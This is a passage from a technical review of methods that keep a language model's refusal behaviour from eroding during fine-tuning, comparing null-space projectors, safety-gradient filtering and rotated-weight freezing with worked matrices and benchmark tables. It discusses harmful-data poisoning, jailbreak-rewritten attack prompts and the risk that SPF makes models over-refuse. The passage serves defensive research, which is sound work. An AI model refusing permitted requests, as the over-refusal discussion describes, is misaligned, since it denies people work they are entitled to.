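An alignment direction comes from comparing two sets of weights, so it shows only indirectly how the model handles a particular request. In null-space methods, the trainer instead runs the safety-aligned model on harmful prompts, records the inputs to each layer, and then allows only updates that leave the layer's output on those inputs unchanged. The model therefore refuses those prompts exactly as it did before, and the trainer doesn't need to know which weights produce the refusal.

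### The null-space condition

Let the columns of X be the inputs a layer receives on the harmful prompts, one per token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning changes the layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, so its output on these inputs goes from WX to WX + ΔW·X. The output stays the same exactly when ΔW·X = 0, which means that every row of ΔW is orthogonal to every column of X.

To keep the update ΔW from changing how the model processes harmful prompts, the trainer multiplies it on the right by a matrix P that projects onto the null space of those prompts. P maps every harmful input in X to zero, so ΔW·P·X = 0 for any ΔW.

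Suppose there is a single harmful input, (1, 0). Its null space consists of the multiples of (0, 1), and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W P = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original update shifts the output for the harmful input by (1, 3), while the projected update leaves it unchanged. For a task input of (0.6, 0.8), the original update shifts the output by (2.2, 5.0) and the projected update by (1.6, 3.2).

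Training can recover that difference if P is applied from the start. If the task needs a shift of (2.2, 5.0), the optimiser can raise the second column of ΔW from (2, 4) to (2.75, 6.25), and the output for the harmful input still doesn't change. This works for any task input that lies at least partly outside the harmful directions, but the smaller that part is, the larger the weights have to be. An input with only a tenth of its length outside the harmful directions needs a column ten times the size of the shift.

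### Choosing an approximate null space

X can have many columns, such as 10,400 for 520 prompts that average 20 tokens. Most methods therefore follow AlphaEdit in replacing X with the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ, which is always 4,096 by 4,096 for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

The substitution is safe because both matrices have the same null space. If a direction v is orthogonal to every harmful input, then Xᵀv = 0, and so Cv = XXᵀv = 0. Conversely, if Cv = 0, then

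$$0 = v^{T}Cv = v^{T}XX^{T}v = \lVert X^{T}v\rVert^{2},$$

and a vector with zero length is zero, so Xᵀv = 0. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, state the same result, but the last step of their proof assumes that XᵀX is invertible, which it generally isn't. The result holds anyway.

Unless the data have some special structure, however, 10,400 vectors will span all 4,096 dimensions, and only ΔW = 0 will satisfy the condition. Fortunately, activations are far from evenly spread across these dimensions. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, plotted the singular values for Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that a few directions dominate. The remaining directions carry little of the activation that harmful prompts produce, so a method can use them for fine-tuning updates.

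The eigenvalue of C for a direction of unit length is the total squared size of the harmful inputs along it. If P keeps only directions with eigenvalues of at most τ, then

$$\lVert \Delta W P X\rVert_F^{2} \le \tau\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^{2}.$$

The cut-off limits how much the outputs can shift relative to the size of the update, so a long or aggressive training run can still move them. The bound also depends on how much data went into C, because C is a sum over tokens, not an average. Counting every prompt twice would double every eigenvalue, so a fixed τ would free fewer directions even though the data contain nothing new. A cut-off reported in one paper is therefore of little use for choosing or interpreting one in another.

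GuardSpace (Zhang et al.) keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are zero and gives no cut-off. Rounding errors make exact zeros very unlikely, so any implementation has to treat some range of small values as zero. That range determines how strong the protection is and how much room remains for learning the task.

### Projecting the output instead of the input

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) also uses harmful prompts but applies the projector on the output side of the update. It runs SVD on WX, the layer's outputs on harmful prompts with safe responses, and collects the leading output directions in a matrix U. It then multiplies the adapter's output by I − UUᵀ, which removes any part along those directions.

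This does not make the change on a harmful input zero. In the example above, let W be the identity matrix, so that the original output on the harmful input is (1, 0). Then U is (1, 0) as well, and

$$(I-UU^{T})\,\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the harmful input, this update shifts the output by (0, 3), from (1, 0) to (1, 3). The new output has the same component along the old one, but it is more than three times as long and points in a very different direction. On the task input, the shift is (0, 5.0) instead of (2.2, 5.0). Further training cannot restore the missing 2.2, because the projector blocks changes to the first output coordinate for every input, harmful or not.

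The SaLoRA paper trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a layer's activations, to recognise harmful prompts with safe responses. After LoRA fine-tuning, the accuracy of the original probes fell by more than 10% in each layer. After SaLoRA, it was about the same as before fine-tuning. This is consistent with the projector protecting the directions in U, since a probe that reads those directions would be little affected. It doesn't show that the rest of the activation was unchanged. In the experiments, U contained 32 directions, under 1% of the 4,096 outputs of a typical matrix in Llama-2-7B.

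Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models for one pass over Alpaca and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. They took harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public dataset, and used 70% of it for calibration and 30% for testing. The table shows the share of responses judged harmful with rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
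| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

Mistral was safer after fine-tuning than before. A method that only preserves behaviour should have left it near its original 47.8%, so something else must have contributed. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened the model's other features, which made the safety features relatively stronger, but they did not test this.

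Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 15,000 commonsense questions with SaLoRA and with LoRA, then tested on eight benchmarks. At rank 16, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% and LoRA 59.2%. The rate of harmful answers was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. Much of SaLoRA's lead on the benchmarks comes from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which it scored 49.3% and LoRA 32.6%. Over the other seven benchmarks, its lead was about 2 points, and at rank 32 the lead disappears.

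SaLoRA's accuracy gain probably comes from its adapter's starting values, not from the projector. SaLoRA starts the adapter from directions that matter for the new task, estimated from the layer's outputs on training examples. With LoRA's ordinary starting values instead, SaLoRA was less accurate than LoRA. The SaLoRA paper attributes this to the projector distorting the gradients and slowing learning. If so, output projection reduces accuracy, and the better starting values hide the loss.

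SaLoRA adds little to training time. Preparing the projector and starting values took 0.12 hours, and the training run that followed took about 3 hours. But when Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA for a comparison, it did worse than every other method they tested, so they left it out. The results may disagree because their training data included harmful examples, which Alpaca does not.

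### GuardSpace

GuardSpace applies the null-space condition to the layer's input. To find the components of W that matter least on harmful prompts, which supply the adapter's starting values, Zhang and colleagues multiply W by the covariance before running SVD:

$$WC = U\Sigma V^{T}.$$

An SVD of WC ranks the components of W by how much they contribute to the output on harmful prompts, while an SVD of W ranks them by size. Suppose W has 2 and 3 on its diagonal, and C has 1 and 0.01. An SVD of W puts the second direction first because 3 is larger than 2, but an SVD of WC puts it last because WC has 2 and 0.03 on its diagonal. Multiplying by C⁻¹ afterwards turns 0.03 back into 3, so GuardSpace would initialize the adapter with this component at full size and freeze the other one. The adapter therefore starts from weights that may matter a lot in general but contribute almost nothing on harmful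 prompts.

In the experiments, the 128 lowest-ranked components of each matrix became the starting values of B and A. The layer computes

$$(W' + BAP)\,x,\qquad W' = W - B_0A_0P,$$

where B₀ and A₀ are those starting values. Before training, the two parts add up to W, so the model behaves exactly as it did.

The starting values require C⁻¹, which doesn't exist if C has a null space, but the projector requires a null space. To compute the starting values, Zhang and colleagues add a small amount to the diagonal of C until it becomes invertible. The projector has to be computed from a covariance without this addition, because the addition removes the zero eigenvalues that define the null space.

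Training used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The tasks were SST-2 (deciding whether a film review is positive), news classification and GSM8K. The table gives the share of harmful answers, as judged by a moderation classifier, followed by task accuracy.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 2.4% / 28.9% | 48.0% / 94.5% | 6.0% / 93.3% | 1.2% / 95.6% |
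| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 2.4% / 13.8% | 56.0% / 23.8% | 14.4% / 26.0% | 3.6% / 28.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 4.8% / 49.0% | 30.0% / 66.4% | 7.2% / 63.4% | 3.2% / 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 2.0% / 77.2% | 50.0% / 69.8% | 4.8% / 74.2% | 2.8% / 70.2% |

GuardSpace kept the share of harmful answers near its original level for every model tested. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on GSM8K with poison ratios from 0 to 20%, the share stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% with GuardSpace but rose from 8.8% to 60.0% with LoRA.

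GuardSpace's results are weakest on Gemma. Fine-tuning made Gemma worse at the task it was being trained on. SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, produced the same share of harmful answers as GuardSpace (2.8%), and its accuracy of 76.2% was six points higher.

Zhang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. For Llama-2 on GSM8K, the projector with LoRA's usual starting values gave 5.2% harmful answers and 26.2% accuracy. The special starting values without the projector gave 52.0% harmful answers and 28.6% accuracy, so the projector provides nearly all the protection and the starting values mostly help with the task.

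That comparison also gives the fairest estimate of how the projector affects accuracy, which fell from 28.6% to 28.0% when the projector was added to an otherwise identical adapter. GuardSpace's lead over LoRA is harder to interpret because GuardSpace's adapters had rank 128 and LoRA's had rank 8. This gave GuardSpace sixteen times as many trainable parameters per adapted matrix, which may account for some of the extra accuracy.

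### How many harmful prompts, and which ones?

The projector can only protect directions that the calibration prompts reveal. When GuardSpace used 120 prompts, Llama-2 still gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time after training on GSM8K. With more than 220 prompts, the figure fell to between 4% and 6% and then levelled off. SaLoRA uses a similar number of calibration prompts, around 300.

Accuracy on school mathematics stayed about the same at every size of harmful prompt set they tried, so the null space apparently had more directions than the task needed. In principle, adding prompts should eventually hurt the task, because it can no longer use any new direction they reveal. This might happen sooner for a task closer to the harmful prompts in vocabulary and subject, such as medicine or computer security.

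The source of the prompts mattered less than their number. Zhang and colleagues compared 520 prompts each from AdvBench, OR-Bench and a set they call RealToxicityPrompts, and an equal mixture of the three. AdvBench gave the highest accuracy and RealToxicityPrompts gave the fewest harmful answers, but all four sets beat AsFT on both measures.

The safest calibration set may not be the one the paper names. The paper calls it RealToxicityPrompts, which is a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text, but the link and citation both point to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful instructions. If the link is right, all the calibration sets consisted largely of written requests to a chatbot, so the test provides little evidence about how different the prompts can be before the protection suffers.

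Papers also differ in which tokens they record. GuardSpace uses only the prompts, whereas SaLoRA adds safe responses. This choice affects how far into the model's answer the protection extends.

### From one layer to the whole model

The condition ΔW·X = 0 applies to each layer separately, but if every trained matrix satisfies it exactly, the whole fine-tuned model gives every possible next word the same probability as before on the calibration prompts. Fine-tuning has not changed the token embeddings, so the first layer receives the same inputs as before. These inputs are columns of its X, so its outputs are also the same. The calculations between the weight matrices, such as attention and normalisation, have not changed either, so the next layer receives its old inputs, which are columns of its own X. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the last.

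Each layer depends on the earlier ones to keep its inputs unchanged, so the guarantee no longer holds if any trained matrix violates the constraint. Output projection violates it at the first layer. In the earlier example, that layer's output changes from (1, 0) to (1, 3), so the next layer receives an input that was not in its calibration data.

The argument also covers only the calibration prompts. The projected update still acts in full on any part of a new prompt's input that lies outside the calibration directions. In the example, a new harmful input of (0.8, 0.6) gets a shift of (1.2, 2.4) from the projected update, compared with (2.0, 4.8) from the original one. Zhang and colleagues expect the protection to carry over to unseen prompts if the calibration set covers enough kinds of malicious purpose, but this has to be tested on unseen harms. Even a calibration prompt counts as new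 if it follows a different system prompt, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones.

Another gap is that if X contains only prompts, the guarantee covers only the probabilities for the first token of the response. Later tokens also depend on activations from the model's own output, which were not in X. The protection is still useful, since a response that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Adding the refusals to X extends the guarantee to every token in them, but it still doesn't apply if the response departs from those refusals because of sampling or because an attacker wrote its opening.

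Approximation weakens the argument even for the calibration prompts. A cut-off above zero lets the first layer's output shift slightly, so the next layer receives inputs that lie partly in its null space, where its own update is not constrained. Suppose the harmful input (1, 0) has drifted to (1, 0.1). The projected update alone now shifts the output by (0.2, 0.4), which has a length of 0.45, more than four times the input drift. Real updates are much smaller, but Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks in which such errors can build up.

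One of GuardSpace's results suggests that such leaks occur. The share of harmful answers stayed low when Zhang and colleagues gave the adapter between 128 and 512 components, but rose sharply with 1,024. If the projector was in place and exact, the number of components could not have affected the answers to prompts like those used for calibration. Zhang and colleagues think the larger adapter takes over weights relevant to safety, which would do harm only where the projector fails to cancel the update.

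### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues argue that a constraint on weights can never be enough. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW and its input from h to h + Δh, then the output before the non-linear step changes by

$$W\Delta h + \Delta W h + \Delta W\Delta h.$$

They drop the last term as negligible. A null-space projector removes the middle term, but the first remains, so the output can change even if the layer's own weights don't.

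For a fixed prompt, though, a layer's input can change by Δh only if an earlier layer's output has changed, and exact constraints on every trained matrix rule that out. The objection therefore applies only to constraints that are approximate or that cover only some of the layers. The same paper's method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC, April 2026), constrains only part of the model. It fine-tunes all the weights but projects only the updates to one matrix per block, the down-projection, which writes the result of the block's feed-forward part back into the model's main stream of activations. All the other weights, including the attention matrices, can change freely, so considerable drift is bound to reach the protected layers.

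CWAC deals with this drift by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. Peng and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They train it on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses. They then select the 100 features most closely tied to safety and record their values in the original model. At every fine-tuning step, they run a batch of harmful prompts and penalise any departure from the recorded values. CWAC therefore needs harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning, unlike GuardSpace. Building the autoencoder took 6.5 hours on one Nvidia A800 processor, and building the projectors took 18 minutes. After that, fine-tuning was less than 10% slower than normal.

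Four models were fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples each from SST-2, news classification and GSM8K. With CWAC, the average share of harmful answers ranged from 9.8% for Llama-3-8B to 24.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 42.2% to 66.0% for plain fine-tuning and 17.6% to 33.7% for AsFT. Average accuracy with CWAC was never more than 0.2 points below plain fine-tuning.

However, some of the accuracy figures are hard to believe. Peng and colleagues report 70.8% on GSM8K for plain fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, whereas Kim and colleagues got 41.2% on the same benchmark when they fine-tuned all the weights of the same model.

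In a separate set of runs, they tested each constraint alone. The table shows the average share of harmful answers and the average accuracy across the three tasks. These averages are recalculated from the individual results because two of the published averages don't match those results.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% / 82.8% | 14.5% / 80.1% | 19.6% / 82.9% | 12.8% / 84.4% |
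| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% / 84.4% | 17.1% / 81.0% | 19.7% / 80.5% | 10.9% / 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% / 83.9% | 19.2% / 82.2% | 31.9% / 82.2% | 23.8% / 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% / 85.0% | 17.0% / 82.8% | 20.0% / 82.5% | 10.1% / 87.7% |

The weight constraint alone removes between 65% and 71% of the harmful answers, even though it covers only one matrix per block. Adding the activation penalty makes Llama-3 and Gemma considerably safer, barely helps Llama-2, and makes Mistral less safe, which doesn't support the claim that both constraints are necessary for every model. Strangely, each constraint alone usually lowers accuracy, but the two together raise it above plain fine-tuning. If the penalty raised accuracy by preventing overfitting, it should also have helped when used alone.

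The protection weakened when higher learning rates made the updates larger. As the rate rose, CWAC's share of harmful answers grew from 35% to 68%, and AsFT's from 47% to 82%. This test was evidently harsher than the others, since even the lowest rate, which would hardly move the weights, gave several times the usual share. The increase is still what one would expect from a projector that leaves most of the model free to change.

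As with SafeAnchor, CWAC's pseudocode projects the gradient and then takes a plain gradient step, but the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam, which can undo the projection unless the code also projects the final update.

### Freezing part of a rotated weight matrix

Kim and colleagues start from the same covariance in WSR-Tune, which they published in October 2026, but they use it to change coordinates instead of building a projector. They run SVD on the activations from harmful prompts with refusals and put the resulting directions into the columns of a matrix U. Each layer's weights then become

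$$\widetilde{W} = WU.$$

Column j of this matrix describes how the layer responds to an input along the direction u_j. Multiplying the matrix by Uᵀ recovers W, so no information is lost.

WSR-Tune next measures how strongly each coefficient affects the loss on safe responses, freezes the 10% with the largest gradients in each layer, and trains the rest. Freezing the coefficient in row i and column j keeps row i of the update orthogonal to u_j. Freezing a whole column would do this for every row, and freezing all the columns with large eigenvalues would reproduce the null-space projector. WSR-Tune therefore applies the null-space constraint only partially, protecting different directions for different outputs.

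In the running example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) already serve as the new coordinates. The null-space projector freezes both coefficients in the first column. If WSR-Tune can freeze only one of the four and picks the one at the top left, the update becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

which shifts the output on the harmful input by (0, 3). One output is safe from change and the other is not, so the layer-by-layer argument does not apply.

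Kim and colleagues measured how much the frozen coefficients covered on prompts they had not used to choose those coefficients. The protected directions accounted for 53% of the squared size of the activations on safety examples and 36% on GSM8K problems. When they applied the same selection rule in the original coordinates, the figures were 32% and 29%. The new coordinates thus make the protection more selective, but nearly half of the squared size of the safety activations remains outside it.

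Kim and colleagues trained the two Llama-3 models on harmless data from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the other models on harmless data from GSM8K. They averaged ASR over four versions of the AdvBench requests, one asked directly and three rewritten by automated jailbreak methods, which disguise a request to get past refusals. They counted an attack as successful if the response didn't begin with a refusal phrase. The table lists ASR, then accuracy.

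| Model | Full fine-tuning | AsFT | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% / 41.2% | 5.3% / 19.7% | 6.9% / 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% / 45.9% | 0.9% / 28.4% | 1.4% / 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% / 21.5% | 7.1% / 7.8% | 6.4% / 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% / 12.1% | 3.4% / 5.7% | 5.6% / 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% / 67.3% | 3.7% / 71.6% | 2.7% / 70.8% |
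| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% / 69.8% | 4.8% / 36.6% | 5.0% / 70.8% |

WSR-Tune was rarely the safest method, but most of the safer ones lost far more accuracy. On Qwen and Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning did little damage, and the improvement was less than one point. Kim and colleagues rank the methods by adding the drop in ASR to the gain in accuracy, which weights the two equally. Someone who cared more about safety could reasonably prefer AsFT on Llama-2-13B.

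WSR-Tune also combines well with data-based methods. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding it to SafeInstr, one such method, cut the attack success rate from 13.6% to 9.5% and slightly raised accuracy.

Little of this seems to come from the change of coordinates. Freezing the most important 10% of the original weights reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 20.8% to 9.2%. Changing coordinates first brought it down to 6.9% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. When Kim and colleagues also rotated or reordered a layer's outputs at random, which adds no information about safety, the ASR rose to between 8.2% and 8.4%, a point or less below the result in the original coordinates. With a single random seed, it is hard to tell an effect of that size from noise.

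The new coordinates helped much more with a Llama-2-7B that Kim and colleagues had safety-tuned themselves. Full fine-tuning left this model with an ASR of 53.8%. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered it to 34.0%, and freezing half lowered it to 18.4%. WSR-Tune reached 14.7% with 10% frozen.

The number of frozen coefficients barely mattered on the chat model. Freezing 1% gave an ASR of 6.8%, freezing 10% gave 6.9%, and freezing 20% gave 5.6%. Safety may depend on very few coefficients in the new coordinates. The change of coordinates may also explain the result, because AdamW adjusts its step for each coefficient separately, so the model trains differently even with nothing frozen. A run in the new coordinates without freezing would separate the two explanations.

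## Can safety gradients show which parts of an update to remove?

A null-space method protects everything a layer does with harmful prompts, including much that has nothing to do with refusing them. The safety gradient is the gradient of the loss on examples of safe responses to harmful requests. It is more specific because it shows how each small change to the weights would affect the probability of a refusal. A trainer who computes it alongside the task gradient can estimate whether a step would make refusals less likely before taking it.

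*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) introduces safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), a training method based on this comparison. A different group developed GuardSpace.

### How SPF works

At each step, SPF computes a task gradient gᵘ from a batch of 64 task examples and a safety gradient gˢ from a single example. The example pairs the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" with a one-line refusal, and it stays the same throughout training. Gradient descent moves the weights by −ηgᵘ, where η is the learning rate, so the safety loss changes to roughly

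$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta-\eta g^{u}) \approx \mathcal{L}_s(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g^{s},g^{u}\rangle.$$

If the dot product ⟨gˢ, gᵘ⟩ is zero or positive, the step does not raise the safety loss, and SPF takes it unchanged. If it is negative, the two gradients conflict. SPF then reshapes both gradients into one matrix per weight matrix, runs a truncated SVD on each safety gradient Gˢ, and keeps its top k output-side directions as the columns of U. It removes those directions from the task gradient:

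$$G \leftarrow G^{u}-UU^{T}G^{u}.$$

As in SaLoRA, the projection acts on the output side, so for that step it blocks changes along the k directions whatever the input.

A small example shows what this removes. Let k = 1 and

$$G^{s}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{u}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of Gˢ and Gᵘ is −3 − 1 = −4, so they conflict. The top direction of Gˢ is (1, 0), and removing it deletes the first row of Gᵘ, which changes the dot product to −1. Some conflict remains because the SVD dropped the second direction of Gˢ. The projection also deleted the entry 2, which played no part in the conflict. Subtracting only the component of Gᵘ along Gˢ would have made the dot product zero and kept 5.4 of the original squared length of 7, while SPF keeps only 2.

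Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe the projection as removing only the components that interfere with safety, but the example contradicts this. Removing more may still be sensible when the safety gradient comes from a single safety example. A layer's inputs vary from one harmful request to another, but refusals may produce similar error signals, which determine the gradient's output-side directions. Removing every part of the update along those directions could protect refusals to requests very different from the safety example.

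SPF also tests for conflict once over the whole model but projects each matrix separately. If one layer contributes −1 to the dot product and another contributes +2, the total is positive, so SPF leaves the harmful change to the first layer in place.

*ASCENT* (October 2026) is more selective. It splits the safety-related part of the update into components and estimates whether the task update helps or harms safety along each one. It penalises only the harmful components, with a stronger penalty on those that matter more for safety.

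### The measurements behind the method

Zhang, Ma and colleagues justify SPF with three measurements. They first measured how many directions are needed to represent each gradient in three safety-aligned models. The table shows the share of a gradient's total squared length in its top 10 directions.

| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
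| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 32% | 40% |

With 100 directions, the shares for Llama are 96%, 77% and 70%. Safety gradients are clearly more concentrated than task gradients, but the reason might have little to do with safety. A layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so short and repetitive texts produce gradients with few directions. Refusals tend to be short and repetitive, while solutions to mathematics problems are longer and more varied. Gradients on short, formulaic answers to harmless questions would be a good control.

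If ten directions hold 85% of the safety gradient's squared length, the part outside them still has √0.15, or about 39%, of the full gradient's length. The projected task gradient can conflict with that part.

For the second measurement, the researchers tracked the cosine between the safety and task gradients while fine-tuning Llama. It was strongly negative for harmful data. For mathematics and code, they call it mostly negative but also say that it oscillates around zero. Two unrelated gradients would have a negative dot product about half the time, so frequent negative values are weak evidence that harmless tasks systematically oppose safety, although they do show that a filter would have something to remove.

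*NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports that the safety and task gradients conflict in a large fraction of steps. It treats the two more equally, picking one at random and removing the part that opposes the other, so sometimes the safety gradient loses the part that conflicts with the task.

The third measurement supports using a single safety example. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared the leading directions of a one-example safety gradient with those of a batch gradient, using an overlap score that is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other. The score was above 0.8 across Llama's layers. If both subspaces have only 10 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the overlap expected by chance would be 10/4,096, or about 0.002, far below the measured score.

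The choice of example mattered somewhat. Three generic examples, each with a vague harmful question, protected Llama about as well as a gradient averaged over 64 varied ones. Examples about one kind of harm protected well against that kind but not always against others.

### Results after five epochs

Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained each model for five epochs (passes over the data) on 100 harmful examples, on GSM8K, or on a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They tested safety with the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, and a classifier judged whether the answers were harmful.

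| Model and data | ASR before | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, SPF | Task score, ordinary / SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | – |
| Llama, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% / 84.7% |
| Llama, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% / 98.0% |
| Mistral, harmful | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | – |
| Mistral, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5% / 51.5% |
| Mistral, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6% / 85.1% |
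| Qwen, harmful | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | – |
| Qwen, mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9% / 80.9% |

SPF prevented almost all the damage from harmful data and lowered task scores by at most half a point. On Llama, with a mix of mathematics and harmful examples, it had an attack success rate of 0.0% and an accuracy of 84.7%. The strongest competing method, DeepAlign, had an attack success rate of 1.5% and an accuracy of 83.6%, and it needed 256 safety examples. SPF took 1.61 hours of processor time, compared with 1.26 for ordinary training.

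Values of k between 10 and 20 worked best in this mixed setting. Ten directions were enough to bring the ASR close to zero. With 100 or more, mathematics accuracy fell noticeably.

### Why did Mistral become safer?

After fine-tuning on mathematics with SPF, Mistral gave harmful answers 1.8% of the time, down from 23.6% before any fine-tuning. As with SaLoRA, which also left Mistral safer than it began, preservation alone can't explain the improvement, because a step orthogonal to the safety gradient leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged.

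Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the steps that SPF doesn't filter. Suppose the dot product of the two gradients alternates between −1 and +1. In ordinary training, the effects of these steps on the safety loss cancel out. SPF removes the −1 steps and keeps the +1 steps, so the safety loss falls steadily. The model in effect trains on the refusal example, although SPF never takes a step along that example's gradient.

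The results for harmful data fit this explanation. With that data, the task gradient opposes safety at nearly every step, so few helpful steps accumulate, and all three models ended within 0.4 points of where they began. Projecting at every step, including the ones that help safety, would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the extra safety should disappear.

A method that lets updates increase refusal but not reduce it could make a model refuse too much. SPF's single example teaches a stock refusal to a vague question, and the easiest way to lower the loss on it may be to refuse more readily. Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. The task scores and MMLU show that the models still answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions, but those questions don't resemble harmful requests. A model that refused to explain how to kill a frozen computer process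 would get the same scores. Without a test for over-refusal, we can't tell how much of Mistral's drop to 1.8% is a real improvement.

### What the safety-drift bound assumes

Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that one projected step can raise the safety loss only slightly:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_t)\le \frac{L_s\eta^{2}}{2}\,\lVert P g^{u}\rVert^{2}.$$

P is the projector, and L_s limits the curvature of the safety loss, or how fast its gradient can change as the weights move. The proof approximates the change in safety loss as a linear term, −η⟨gˢ, Pgᵘ⟩, plus a curvature term. If the projected step is exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient, the linear term is zero and only the curvature term remains.

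The proof makes the strong assumption of exact orthogonality, relying on an "ideal safety projector" that removes the entire gradient of the safety loss. The real projector removes only the top k directions of a gradient from one example, so some conflict can remain, as the small example showed. The bound also doesn't cover harmful requests whose safety gradients differ from the one used.

The missing term can easily be larger than the bound. Suppose, for illustration, that η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, gradients have length 1 and L_s = 100. The bound is then 2 × 10⁻⁸ per step. If the projected gradient still has a dot product of −0.01 with the safety gradient, the missing term raises the safety loss by a further 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, ten times as much. Whatever these values are, a small learning rate can't make up for an inaccurate projector. Halving the learning rate divides the bound by four but the missing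 term only by two, and training then needs about twice as many steps to cover the same distance, so the missing term adds about the same total to the safety loss.

Adding up the steps gives a bound on the whole run:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_T)-\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_0)]\le L_s\eta\,\big(\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_T)\big)+\frac{L_sL\eta^{3}}{2}\,T\sigma_u^{2}.$$

The first term grows with the progress made on the task loss 𝓛ᵤ. The second covers noise from sampling batches, where T is the number of steps, σᵤ² is the variance of the task gradient, and L is the curvature limit for the task loss. This noise term appears too small because the derivation leaves out the way batch noise lengthens each step. That effect adds up to L_sη²Tσᵤ²/2 over the run, which is at least as large as the published noise term whenever η ≤ 1/L, a condition the proof requires.

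*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same mathematics in reverse, training a model to be safer while projecting the safety gradient away from directions that matter for general ability. It recomputes those directions only every few steps, so it claims orthogonality only "up to refresh lag and stochastic gradient noise". SPF recomputes its directions whenever it detects a conflict, which avoids the lag but not the noise.

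### How the optimiser can undo the projection

SPF has the same mismatch as SafeAnchor and CWAC, because its pseudocode and proofs use plain gradient descent but its experiments used AdamW. AdamW divides each entry of a running average of the gradients by that entry's typical recent size. If D is the diagonal matrix for this rescaling, the step is proportional to DPgᵘ instead of Pgᵘ. P guarantees that ⟨gˢ, Pgᵘ⟩ = 0 in the ideal case, but ⟨gˢ, DPgᵘ⟩ is generally not zero unless D scales every relevant entry equally.

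Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the task gradient is (1, −2). Their dot product is −5, and projection changes the task gradient to (1.6, −1.2), which is orthogonal to the safety gradient. AdamW then divides each entry by its typical recent size. If those sizes are 1.6 and 0.4, the projected gradient becomes (1, −3), whose dot product with (3, 4) is −9. Without projection, the rescaled gradient would have been (0.625, −5), with a dot product of about −18. So the projection removed only about half of the conflict that would otherwise have reached the weights.

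The running average causes a smaller problem because it contains earlier gradients, which SPF projected away from earlier safety directions or, if there was no conflict, did not project at all. AdamW's weight decay also moves the weights, and SPF does not project that change.

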